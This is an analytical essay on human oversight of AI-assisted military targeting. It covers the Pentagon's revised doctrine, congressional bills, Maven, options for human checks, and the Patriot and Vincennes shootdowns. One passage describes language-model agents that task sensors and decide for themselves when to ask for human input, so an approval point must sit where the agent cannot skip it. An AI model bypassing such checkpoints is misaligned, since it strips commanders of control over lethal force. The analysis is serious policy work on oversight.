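In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on how a target moves from detection to strike, but it has not published the text. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report based on internal documents. Under the existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. The new doctrine describes systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

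The effect on human control depends on which steps those are, and the published accounts do not identify them. Software that ordered a new satellite image whenever an entry grew old would add the kind of check that was missing at Minab. Software that sent nominations to reviewers unprompted could overload the staff. If software began assigning aircraft to a target unless someone objected, the person responsible for that step would move from in the loop to on the loop.

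A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not autonomously select or strike targets, and that military personnel still make the decisions on the use of force. This is consistent with the doctrine, because software can start a step without making the final decision. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the doctrine's revision took several years and drew on lessons from different operations.

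They are less informative than they sound, however. If Sari is right that each stage of selection narrows the possibilities, then software that flags and ranks targets does part of the selecting. At Minab, where Maven reportedly recommended the school site, a person apparently made the final decision, but the software had already helped determine what that person considered. The official's assurance covers only the final decision and doesn't make clear how the earlier choices were made.

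### Where the proposal in Congress stands

Members of the House of Representatives have tried to bring those earlier choices under Directive 3000.09 through the annual defence bill. As summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the bill would make the Pentagon update its policies on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The new policies would have to cover approval, testing, human involvement and the records needed for an audit, and provide for retesting systems quickly, presumably after a change.

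Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the bill's list of uses: "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". Maven does most or all of these. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the proposal would be a "big change". He explained that planners used to ask software how to strike a target they had chosen, and now also ask it what to attack and with which weapons. In the older process, planners with different expertise checked one another's work. Clark thinks it is almost impossible to see how AI reaches the same decisions.

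Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but worries that rules will not loosen fast enough as the software improves. His concern is reasonable for limits written into a statute, but it applies less to the House proposal, which gives the Pentagon a year to write the rules and leaves most of their content to the department. The policies would need procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. But the Pentagon might meet the requirement for human involvement by having one officer approve a long list of targets. The audit records could be more useful than that requirement, if they showed whether the officer had opened the entries.

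The Senate Armed Services Committee completed its own version on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), this version would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law and spell out more of what the standard requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The text would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

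Democratic senators wrote most of this language, and the Republican majority accepted it. One of the Democrats, Mark Kelly of Arizona, wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It assigned the department's operational testing office to check that they work in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

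The Senate's rules are more demanding than the House's, but many of them suit drones better than target lists. An operator can take manual control of a drone that is heading for the wrong vehicle, but manual control can't correct a list that includes a school, because the software has finished its work by the time anyone reads the entry. The record-keeping rule would be more useful for target lists, since it could preserve the source and age of the information behind each recommendation. The House text has the advantage of explicitly naming target development and planning.

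None of this is law yet. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by 15 October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the negotiated text, but it is uncertain whether the House's wording on target selection survived the negotiations. Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that the final provisions on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from both drafts. Unless Congress or the Pentagon extends its scope, Directive 3000.09 will continue to apply only to weapons, and the Pentagon will decide how closely people must check Maven's recommendations.

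## At which steps does a human check do the most good?

Human checks are most valuable at two points that can be weeks apart. One is when a headquarters sets the criteria for targets, because a mistake there affects every nomination that follows. The other is just before a crew releases the weapon, because no one can see who is at the site until then. In between, another approval helps if the approver knows something the earlier reviewers did not, or has to decide how much harm to accept.

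Writers on military AI have defended four arrangements for human checks: approving each strike at the end, building human judgement into the system early, adjusting the checks to the risk, and supervising the system as a whole.

### Approval just before the strike

The best argument for a final check is that the situation can change after planners finish their work. Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), argued that the law of war calls for a person to weigh the situation one last time before an attack. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed that the commander making this check should be able to notice changes since the attack was planned, have time to think about the target, and have a quick way to call the attack off.

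*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) asks Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. It argues that militaries most want autonomy when events move fast or communications fail, and that current models are most fragile in those conditions. But it adds that automation bias is also worst then, so the person approving the strike would be least reliable too.

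Final approval is weak mainly because the approver can only accept or reject what the earlier steps produced. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when software highlights a single building. The commander can refuse to strike it, but cannot choose a better target that the software ranked too low to display. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, also suggests that putting people inside a very fast process may make the whole process work worse, even if people judge better than machines.

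### Judgement built in early

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Annett and Giordano propose moving human control to an earlier stage by translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights that the software applies throughout an operation. They call the usual promise of human approval before any lethal force "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a person sees the final request, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. Requiring approval of every intermediate step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

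They describe this with a formula borrowed from signal processing. A(f) is the system's behaviour, sorted by how often each part of it changes. Slow parts include the commander's intent and policy limits, and fast parts include reactions to local events. W(f) is a weight that people set for each part, and S(f) is what the system ends up doing. In effect:

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

The weights can be applied selectively. They might limit how far a drone may leave its route to chase a vehicle, while its standing instruction to stay away from a hospital remains fully in force.

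The formula leaves out the hardest part, which is deciding what the weights should be. It also suits preferences better than prohibitions, because a system can give less weight to speed but should not give less weight to a rule against bombing a hospital. Annett and Giordano report no trial of the idea.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, makes a clearer case for early control in an article for the Modern War Institute. In his example, soldiers have a report linking a threat to a white van, and a white van appears. Its colour is weak evidence, so they look at how it moves, when it arrived and whether it behaves like other local traffic. Santoro argues that engineers can put those cues in a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Someone also has to decide how to balance missed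 threats against attacks on harmless vans, and Santoro thinks it should not be a tired operator with only seconds to decide.

In the launcher example, the machine's original settings flag 45 of the 50 launchers and 47.5 harmless objects. If a stricter threshold flagged 35 launchers and 9.5 harmless objects, it would flag 38 fewer harmless objects but miss ten more launchers. No accuracy test can show whether that is a good trade, and if commanders never discuss it, whoever configured the software has made the decision for them.

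Santoro also responds to the argument that war is too unpredictable for rules made in advance. He asks why one person under pressure would do better in a situation so new that a model trained on extensive data cannot handle it. Often that person would not, but someone who recognises that a situation is unfamiliar can hold fire, or radio a patrol that passed the van an hour ago. Santoro objects to relying on an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses", and this objection is much weaker when the operator has another source of information.

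Early judgements also go out of date. With a threshold that makes about half of the machine's nominations correct in a region with 50 launchers, only 8 percent are correct in a region with five. Even if the designers chose the threshold well for the first region, someone has to notice that the force has moved to the second.

### Checks that tighten and loosen

Lowrance and colleagues, then at the US Army War College, designed a controller that sets the amount of human checking separately for each target. Its two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 100, are the AI's confidence in its detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets on a dial. When both are low, a person must verify the output of every step. When both are high, software handles everything up to the final authorisation, which a person always gives. At the middle setting, software can proceed alone through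 the earlier steps only if its classification and its estimate of unintended harm meet strict thresholds.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories, so that a small change in a score does not abruptly change the outcome. In one example, a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. This gives four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rule assigns each combination a value of 0 for minimum human involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. If the four values were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, their average would be 0.5, and the controller would set human involvement to moderate. It would set involvement to minimum if the average were below 0.25 and to maximum if it were above 0.75.

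Reviewing the nominations that the software scores lowest lets staff spend their time where mistakes are more likely. Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations and staff can review 200 properly. It gives 800 a high score, of which 16 are wrong, and 200 a low score, of which 80 are wrong. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors they examine, they would catch 72 by reviewing the low-scoring nominations, but only about 17 by reviewing 200 chosen at random.

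That benefit depends on the scores being reliable. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn in *Beyond Targeting* that AI classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence. Suppose also that 50 of the high-scoring nominations are former military buildings that an outdated database still lists as bases. Nothing in the software's data would lower their scores, so the controller would not send any of them for extra checking before the final authorisation. The school at Minab could well have been in this group.

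The age of the intelligence should be one of the additional inputs that Lowrance and colleagues allow for. Staff should also check some high-scoring nominations at random. A sample of 40 would contain 0.8 errors on average if the scores worked as expected, and 3.3 with the old buildings included. The dial is harder to fix, because a commander in a hurry can turn it up. The designers left experiments with the controller for future work, so its effect on speed and errors was unknown when they described it.

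Software that runs the targeting process itself could undermine the whole arrangement of human checks. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines language-model agents, which can carry out a series of tasks on their own. According to a summary by BABL AI, such an agent can task sensors, switch data sources and decide when to ask for human input. A headquarters that wants a fixed approval point would have to build it outside the agent, where the agent cannot skip it.

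Researchers at the US National Defense University also favour adjustable control. The university's Institute for National Strategic Studies, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, recommends moving authority between people and machines as the pace, uncertainty and risk of escalation change. In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano set out five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the software does | What people do | Main risk |
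|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Make each decision | Too much confidence in the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Decide, relying partly on the software | Fewer options get considered |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Watch and intervene | Watching becomes passive |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within set missions | Design and authorise in advance | Nobody is clearly responsible |
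| 5. High | Adapts and acts in complex settings | Oversee strategy from a distance | Escalation and loss of command |

Annett and Giordano argue that danger grows when people stop engaging with the system, not simply because the software does more. That is a useful correction, but a level describes a task better than it describes a platform. Maven works at level 2 when it ranks targets, and closer to level 3 when it sends orders to an artillery unit after someone approves a target. If the whole platform were labeled "level 2", a headquarters could not tell from the label which steps need a signature.

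The same essay calls for mandatory human checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds", but the authors' Breaking Defense article complains about stopping an automated process for human input. The two positions are compatible if the checkpoints are rare. However, neither piece gives an example of a threshold, so it is hard to tell how often their system would stop.

### Supervising the whole system

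Some failures are visible only to a person who sees many cases. Suppose five reviewers each reject two fuel tankers that the software has labelled as launchers. Each reviewer may not find two errors unusual. A supervisor who sees all ten rejections, and knows that engineers updated the model the day before, has good reason to stop using it. Santoro wants operators to do this kind of monitoring, watching for unusual outputs and gradual changes in patterns instead of second-guessing each decision under fire.

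Supervision is difficult without the individual checks it is meant to replace. The ten rejections exist only because five people looked at tankers. If nobody reviews nominations, the supervisor has to learn about mistakes from the results of strikes. A supervisor who waits for ten confirmed mistakes before stopping a system that is wrong a fifth of the time will wait through 50 strikes on average, and more if investigators confirm only some of the mistakes.

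Supervisors' attention may also wane when they do nothing but monitor displays, according to *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College. The article cites work by John Zerilli and colleagues on how control can become harder as AI improves. Automatic alerts, such as one that goes off when the rejection rate doubles, are therefore likely to help a supervisor more than an instruction to stay vigilant.

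The supervisor must also be able to stop the system. Hudson points out that the United States has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after a strike causes grave civilian harm. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes limiting autonomous systems with an enforcement layer, separate software that controls what a system may do while it runs. Testers could try it on a range beforehand, and investigators could read its records afterwards. The layer would help when someone can state a precise limit, such as a boundary on a map. It would help less with a list of buildings that were all inside the boundary and labelled as bases.

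### The argument against "the loop"

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the phrase "human in the loop" has confused the debate, partly because people can draw the loop wherever they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering, but only on the loop if the process covers just speed and the distance to the next car. The phrase also sets no minimum standard, so a person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on is as much in the loop as one who studies the evidence.

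DiNapoli's best example is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The Navy's first investigation blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. People who look only at the human in the loop tend to miss design causes like this one. DiNapoli also objects that the idea of a loop puts the machine at the centre and people around it.

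DiNapoli instead proposes that control is generally meaningful if a person can understand a system and shape its outcomes. People can exercise control as designers and testers, operators, or supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. Similarly, a father in a park can let his four-year-old walk ahead because he has spent years teaching the child to stop at the road, but he takes the hand of a neighbour's child, whom he knows less well.

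This describes targeting better than the loop does, because it includes the work done before and after an approval. But the roles can only partly replace one another. Testing can show that software recognises launchers, but not whether a family has parked beside one this morning. DiNapoli compares a supervisor to someone making popcorn, who cannot control each kernel but can stop the microwave if it starts to burn. A supervisor who intervenes at that point is too late to prevent some of the harm.

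### Six decisions compared

A human check does more good when the checker can draw on information the machine lacks, when a mistake will soon be impossible to undo, or when the decision involves a value judgement. It does less good when there is no time to do it properly.

According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the standard cycle in a planned US air campaign takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's flights. It allows 12 hours for guidance, 24 for developing and nominating targets, 30 for choosing weapons and assigning aircraft, and six for writing the orders. Some stages overlap, and the target list closes 36 hours before the flights start. The table uses these figures where they apply and rough estimates elsewhere.

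| Decision | Can a checker know something the machine doesn't? | Can an error still be reversed? | Is there a value judgement? | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target criteria | Yes, such as the campaign's aims and local customs | Yes, but it affects every nomination until someone notices | Yes, on how to balance missed threats against mistaken strikes | Often weeks; 12 hours for daily guidance |
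| Nomination | Only with another source or relevant expertise | Yes | Little, apart from priority | Up to 24 hours; minutes for a moving target |
| Legal classification | Yes, such as who now uses a building | Yes, until the strike | Some, in doubtful cases | Usually until the list closes |
| Civilian harm estimate | Yes, such as where displaced families are sheltering | Yes, until the strike | Not in the estimate, but in deciding what harm to accept | Part of the 30 hours for weapons and aircraft |
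| Release of the weapon | Yes, with a live view of the site | Rarely | Yes, if the situation has changed | Minutes or seconds |
| Damage assessment | Yes, from people at the site | The strike cannot be; the record can | Little | Hours for a first look, weeks for a full one |

The case for a separate signature is clearest for target criteria. If an officer who did not write the criteria spends eight hours reviewing them, and the software then uses them for 1,000 nominations, that is about 29 seconds of review per nomination. This review is also the only point at which someone can weigh the two kinds of error against each other for the whole campaign. The officer should sign again when the force moves to a new region or engineers change the model.

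A second signature on every target nomination is often a poor use of time. If the only question is whether an object is a launcher, another sensor would usually help more than a second reviewer looking at the same photograph. Staff could reserve the second signature for nominations on which two sources disagree.

The case for requiring a human signature on a target's **legal classification** depends on the type of target. A tank in an open field needs little discussion. A building that has changed hands, a bridge that civilians also use, or a person whom software has linked to an armed group needs a reviewer who can check information outside the target folder, because these are the targets where a mistaken label is most likely to endanger civilians.

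The **civilian harm** decision has two parts that need different people. Software and trained staff can estimate how many people are nearby, and a specialist with outside sources can check the estimate. The commander then has to decide whether the military advantage justifies the harm. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* similarly recommends that AI support people who assess proportionality and military necessity but not replace them. A separate signature is worth a delay here, except perhaps when waiting would expose other people to an imminent attack.

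A human check at **release** is worth the delay if the person signing can see the site. An officer who has only the target folder can confirm that the paperwork is complete, but earlier reviewers could have done that and had more time to do it.

**Damage assessment** is the step where adding an independent reviewer causes the least delay. The strike is over, so the review can hold up only a second attack on the same target. It comes too late to help the people the strike killed, but it can stop a mistaken strike from being recorded as a success and influencing the next target list. The reviewer should come from outside the unit that chose the target.

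### What only a last look can catch

Even perfect planning the day before a strike cannot reveal facts that arise only shortly before it. For example, a bus may break down beside the target, a family may move into an empty house, or soldiers inside a building may come out to surrender.

The longer the gap between the last check and the strike, the more likely it is that civilians have arrived in the meantime. If there is a 1 percent chance each hour that civilians arrive at an empty site and stay, they will be at about 11 percent of the sites that were empty when staff checked them after 12 hours, and about 30 percent after 36 hours. Checking again within the last hour before the strike cuts the figure to about 1 percent, if the person checking can see civilians who are there.

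This is one reason to welcome some automation. Producing the aircraft schedule takes up a large part of the 72-hour cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could do it in minutes, followed by a few hours of human review, which would let staff check targets closer to the time of the strike. They also warn that commanders may respond to faster software by cutting the time and people available for judgement. Automation makes the strikes safer only if the headquarters spends some of the saved time on checking.

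A last look is much less useful against a mistake in the criteria. Suppose a headquarters decided weeks earlier to treat all municipal police as members of an armed group, although in this town they only direct traffic and investigate thefts. The software nominates a police van, and a drone operator watches it, reads the markings and confirms that it is the van in the folder. The strike is still a mistake, even though the identification is correct. A very attentive operator might ask why the van is a target, but the job at that point is to confirm a match.

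A final check also cannot reveal what the system left out. An operator watching one building will not discover that the software omitted a safer target or failed to detect a launcher elsewhere. To catch those errors, someone has to examine the criteria or search some of the raw images without the software's cues.

Either an early check or a late one can catch an outdated record. A live view might have saved the school at Minab, but a criterion requiring a recent image of every building would have caught the error earlier, before anyone was waiting to launch.

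### Making the check a real one

An approval at the right step achieves little if the reviewer has no practical way to disagree. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) lists three measures that Talbert proposes: the analyst who finds a target should not be the commander who authorises the attack, the software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, and the reviewer should have to write a one-sentence reason. Planting known errors and forcing staff to review old data would address other weaknesses.

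**Separating the finder from the approver** protects against people's attachment to their own work. US doctrine already partly separates them, since someone other than the author reviews each target folder and a senior officer validates the target. When software finds the target, every human approver is separate from the finder, so the value of the check depends on whether the approver has separate information. An approver who reads only the software's summary has no independent basis for checking it. Forces have long used this separation, which shows that it is workable but not how many errors it prevents.

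The face-matching study comes closest to an experimental test of **hiding the machine's score**. Its results suggest a trade-off between resisting bad advice and accepting good advice, which the military experiments did not measure.

The measure may also fail to hide the software's verdict. If the review queue contains only objects the software has flagged, the analyst knows its verdict on each one without seeing a score. To conceal the verdict, a headquarters would have to mix in unflagged objects. In the launcher example, adding as many unflagged objects as there are nominations would double the work and find an average of only 0.5 missed launchers. A smaller number of chosen lookalikes might provide most of the benefit.

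Written reasons take little effort, but they can become formulaic. "Matches launcher profile" would fit every entry on the list, while "Thermal image at 04:10 shows a warm engine" gives a later investigator something to check. Written reasons would lose most of their value if reviewers let a language model draft them.

**Forcing a review of old data** is difficult with an alert that commanders can dismiss. Before the Iran campaign, senior commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts about ageing intelligence. That doesn't show whether a stricter version would work. Software could remove an expired target from the list until someone adds a new observation, and require a named officer to justify each exception separately. A commander could still insist on keeping expired targets, but not with one decision for the whole list. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 exceptions would take more than eight hours.

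Such a rule also works only if everyone uses the same list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staff in recent air campaigns kept much of their target planning in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different headquarters. If staff move a target to the no-strike list, someone with an old copy may still plan to attack it. A shared database would fix that problem, but it would also spread a wrong entry to everyone at once, so reviewing old entries would become more important.

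A headquarters could measure whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in the material they review. Airport security services already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. This shows that the method is practical in another kind of visual search, although a bag screener can open a suspicious bag and a targeting analyst usually cannot visit a building to check it.

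The results take time to become useful. If a cell catches 16 of 20 planted errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. If it catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to 74 to 85 percent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers who reject every picture of a crane may still approve a former barracks that is now a school, so some tests should contain outdated records.

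Planting false targets to test reviewers is dangerous, because one that reaches an aircraft could get someone killed. The test entries should use invented locations, and the software should block them before anyone assigns a weapon. A force would learn more from planting errors than from any of the other measures, because it could also see whether those measures had raised the share of errors that reviewers catch.

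### Staff decisions outside targeting

Software can now draft many other decisions that headquarters staff make. DiNapoli sets aside logistics, training and administration because they appear less problematic than targeting. Many of these decisions need no special sign-off, but staff can use the questions in the table to identify some that do.

Ammunition supply is a good example. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that Maven could keep a draft resupply order up to date for a commander to review and send. Units' stock reports are known for being incomplete and inaccurate, so an officer who can call the unit may have information that the software lacks. A routine order needs only a quick review because it is easy to correct the next day. But a plan that sends a convoy down a dangerous road, or leaves one unit short so that another can keep firing, should have a commander's signature.

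In air operations, software can assign radio frequencies and call signs, and a simple program can check them for conflicts. A person should approve a late change that takes away a refuelling or rescue aircraft, because the crew that depended on it may have no alternative. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also propose using AI to prepare versions of orders that are safe to share with foreign partners. An officer should sign those versions before they go out, because disclosing a secret is irreversible.

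Changes to the targeting software also merit signed approval, even though they may look like technical maintenance. An engineer who lowers a confidence threshold, extends the permitted age of intelligence or removes a data source can alter hundreds of later target nominations.

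## What happens to approval when there are only seconds to decide?

A ship's radar might first detect an anti-ship missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres per second when it is about 25 kilometres away. The crew then has about 83 seconds before it hits, or about 28 seconds if it flies three times as fast. An interceptor needs some of that time to reach the missile, so if someone had to study and approve each shot, the missile could arrive first. Militaries accepted this argument long ago. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists weapons that can already select and engage targets under defined conditions, including the Phalanx gun that protects ships, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air-defence missiles.

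The argument holds for incoming missiles, but not for every fast campaign. The United States chose the pace of its strikes on Iran, and many of the targets were buildings.

### Approving and vetoing

A person is "in the loop" if an attack needs their approval, and "on the loop" if it proceeds unless they veto it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, points out that a person may also have limited time to use the veto. If they can judge every case before the deadline, the two arrangements produce the same results. If time runs out before they decide, the attack goes ahead under the veto arrangement but not under the approval one.

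Suppose air-defence software labels 100 radar tracks as incoming missiles, but ten of them are friendly aircraft. The operator has time to judge only half of each group, and always judges correctly. If the operator must approve each shot, the battery fires at 45 missiles and no aircraft, and the other 45 missiles get through. If the operator has only a veto, the battery fires at all 90 missiles and at five aircraft. A commander defending a city might accept the danger to five friendly crews in order to engage 45 more missiles, but one defending an empty runway probably should not.

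### Permission given in advance

A commander can also authorise attacks before any target appears, by allowing a weapon to engage a certain type of target, such as missiles, within a certain area and time. The commander then has to predict what else might enter the area and look like a missile, rather than judge whether a particular object is one.

Suppose ten friendly aircraft cross the area every hour, and the software would mistake one in 1,000 of them for a missile. The expected number of mistakes is 0.01 if the permission lasts one hour and 7.2 if it lasts 30 days. A commander who checks the flight schedule and renews the permission every hour is still making decisions about the aircraft in the area, while one who leaves the weapon switched on for a month decided before most of those flights took off. A landmine is the extreme case. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, noted in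 Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026) that a landmine, once in place, cannot distinguish friend from foe and is difficult to recall.

Limits on target type work well when harmless objects lack the feature the weapon uses to identify targets. No airliner now in service flies at twice the speed of sound, so a rule that allows attacks only on objects that fast would spare all of them. Such a rule is much harder to write for fighter aircraft. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) recorded Iranian F-14 fighters patrolling at 350 to 400 knots, while Airbus airliners normally climbed at 350 to 370, so no speed limit could have separated the two.

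### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged their missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none caused any damage.

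The Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down about one coalition flight in 20,500. But two of the 11 targets they fired at, or 18 percent, were friendly. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, gives 25 percent because it also counts the F-16 incident. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a tiny error rate could make friendly aircraft a large share of the targets.

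The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot battery had followed its self-defence rules and misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it had seemed to the crew to be working normally. The British inquiry also faulted Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the training.

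The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and very little information to check the classification against. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only through another battery's radio. More time might not have helped unless the crew could have used it to ask which friendly aircraft were returning.

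The F/A-18 case shows that adding sensors can create an error. *Machine Failing* links the error to "ghost tracks", false missile paths that appeared when Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft. Anyone who took the second radar as confirmation of the first would have been relying on part of what caused the error.

The Defense Science Board's findings only partly support the usual reading of these cases as automation bias. The board found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But it also blamed weak links between air-defence systems and the poor performance of the identification equipment, which had shown up in many training exercises. Its members remained "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix the identification problem. There had been years to fix it, so a lack of time to decide cannot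 explain that failure.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The cruiser's crew thought the airliner was an F-14 diving towards them. Seven minutes after it took off, they shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

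Kahn and colleagues described this as a case in which the crew rejected a correct machine identification. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft. Kahn co-wrote that study, and Kahn and colleagues cite it, so the two accounts are not independent. The official investigation supports the narrower claim that Aegis accurately recorded the aircraft's course, speed and altitude. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had correct data but no machine identification to reject.

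They made two main mistakes with that data. The first was attributing to the airliner a military identification code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. An operator had selected the airliner's track as it left the airport, but the equipment that queried aircraft for their codes stayed aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Someone then labelled the track "F-14" on the ship's large display, where others could have taken the label for new evidence rather than a colleague's mistake.

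The second mistake was about altitude. In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, while Aegis recorded a steady climb to more than 12,000 feet. Three other people supported the report, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view independently. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. He later said he "had no reason to doubt them".

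Investigators suggested that stress had led the petty officer to distort the data to fit what he expected, or that he had read out the shrinking distance as if it were altitude. *Machine Failing* suggests another possible cause: Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. According to the official timeline, someone on the Vincennes selected the old number for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. That makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that the old number caused the false report.

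The captain, Will Rogers, knew about the aircraft for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off. When an officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, he raised his hand to acknowledge the warning. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, the captain judged the aircraft harmless, and two of the crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrimage flight. Their judgement was easier in one respect, because the aircraft was not heading straight for them.

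US Department of Defense investigators concluded that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data from his combat system. Their superiors disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it would have been decisive, because he thought a captain facing an unknown aircraft that ignored repeated warnings had good reason to fire anyway. If so, accurate reports might not have saved the airliner.

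### How each service prepared its crews

Patriot and Aegis offered similar settings, from manual identification to automatic fire that a person could halt, but CSET's comparison shows that the US Army and Navy used them differently.

| | Patriot, US Army | Aegis, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Army guidance in 2002 favoured automatic engagement | Several sailors worked on identifying each track, even with automatic modes available |
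| Training | Rote drills, fast reactions and trust in the system | Emphasis on the crew's responsibility and on equipment that may fail |
| Error in the accidents | Software classified aircraft as missiles | Crew attached the wrong code to an aircraft and misreported its altitude |

Two sets of accidents cannot show which approach is safer. The Vincennes killed far more people because its target was an airliner, not because the Navy trusted its software less. Some of the Navy evidence also comes from a 1991 manual, written after the shootdown. The manual advises crews to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct reply to an identification query, so even an approach that favours human judgement can include a default that leads to firing.

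The Patriot cases also weaken the idea that requiring approval would have been enough. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which is sensible if they also get better information. But the sailors on the Vincennes had plenty of control and still misidentified the aircraft they shot down.

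A better display can help when there is no time for a longer check, but someone has to decide to include it years earlier. The Aegis consoles showed altitude as a number, so a sailor had to compare readings taken at different moments to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. According to *Machine Failing*, Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of the technology, argued in the 1970s for an indicator of whether aircraft were rising or falling. The contractor did not include one. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, a single word that a captain could read in a second.

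### What a delay costs

When nobody can finish checking in time, a commander has to choose which mistake to risk. Let p be the probability that an approaching object is a real threat, D the harm if the crew waits and it is one, and E the harm if they fire and it is not. Firing at once causes less expected harm when:

p > E ÷ (D + E)

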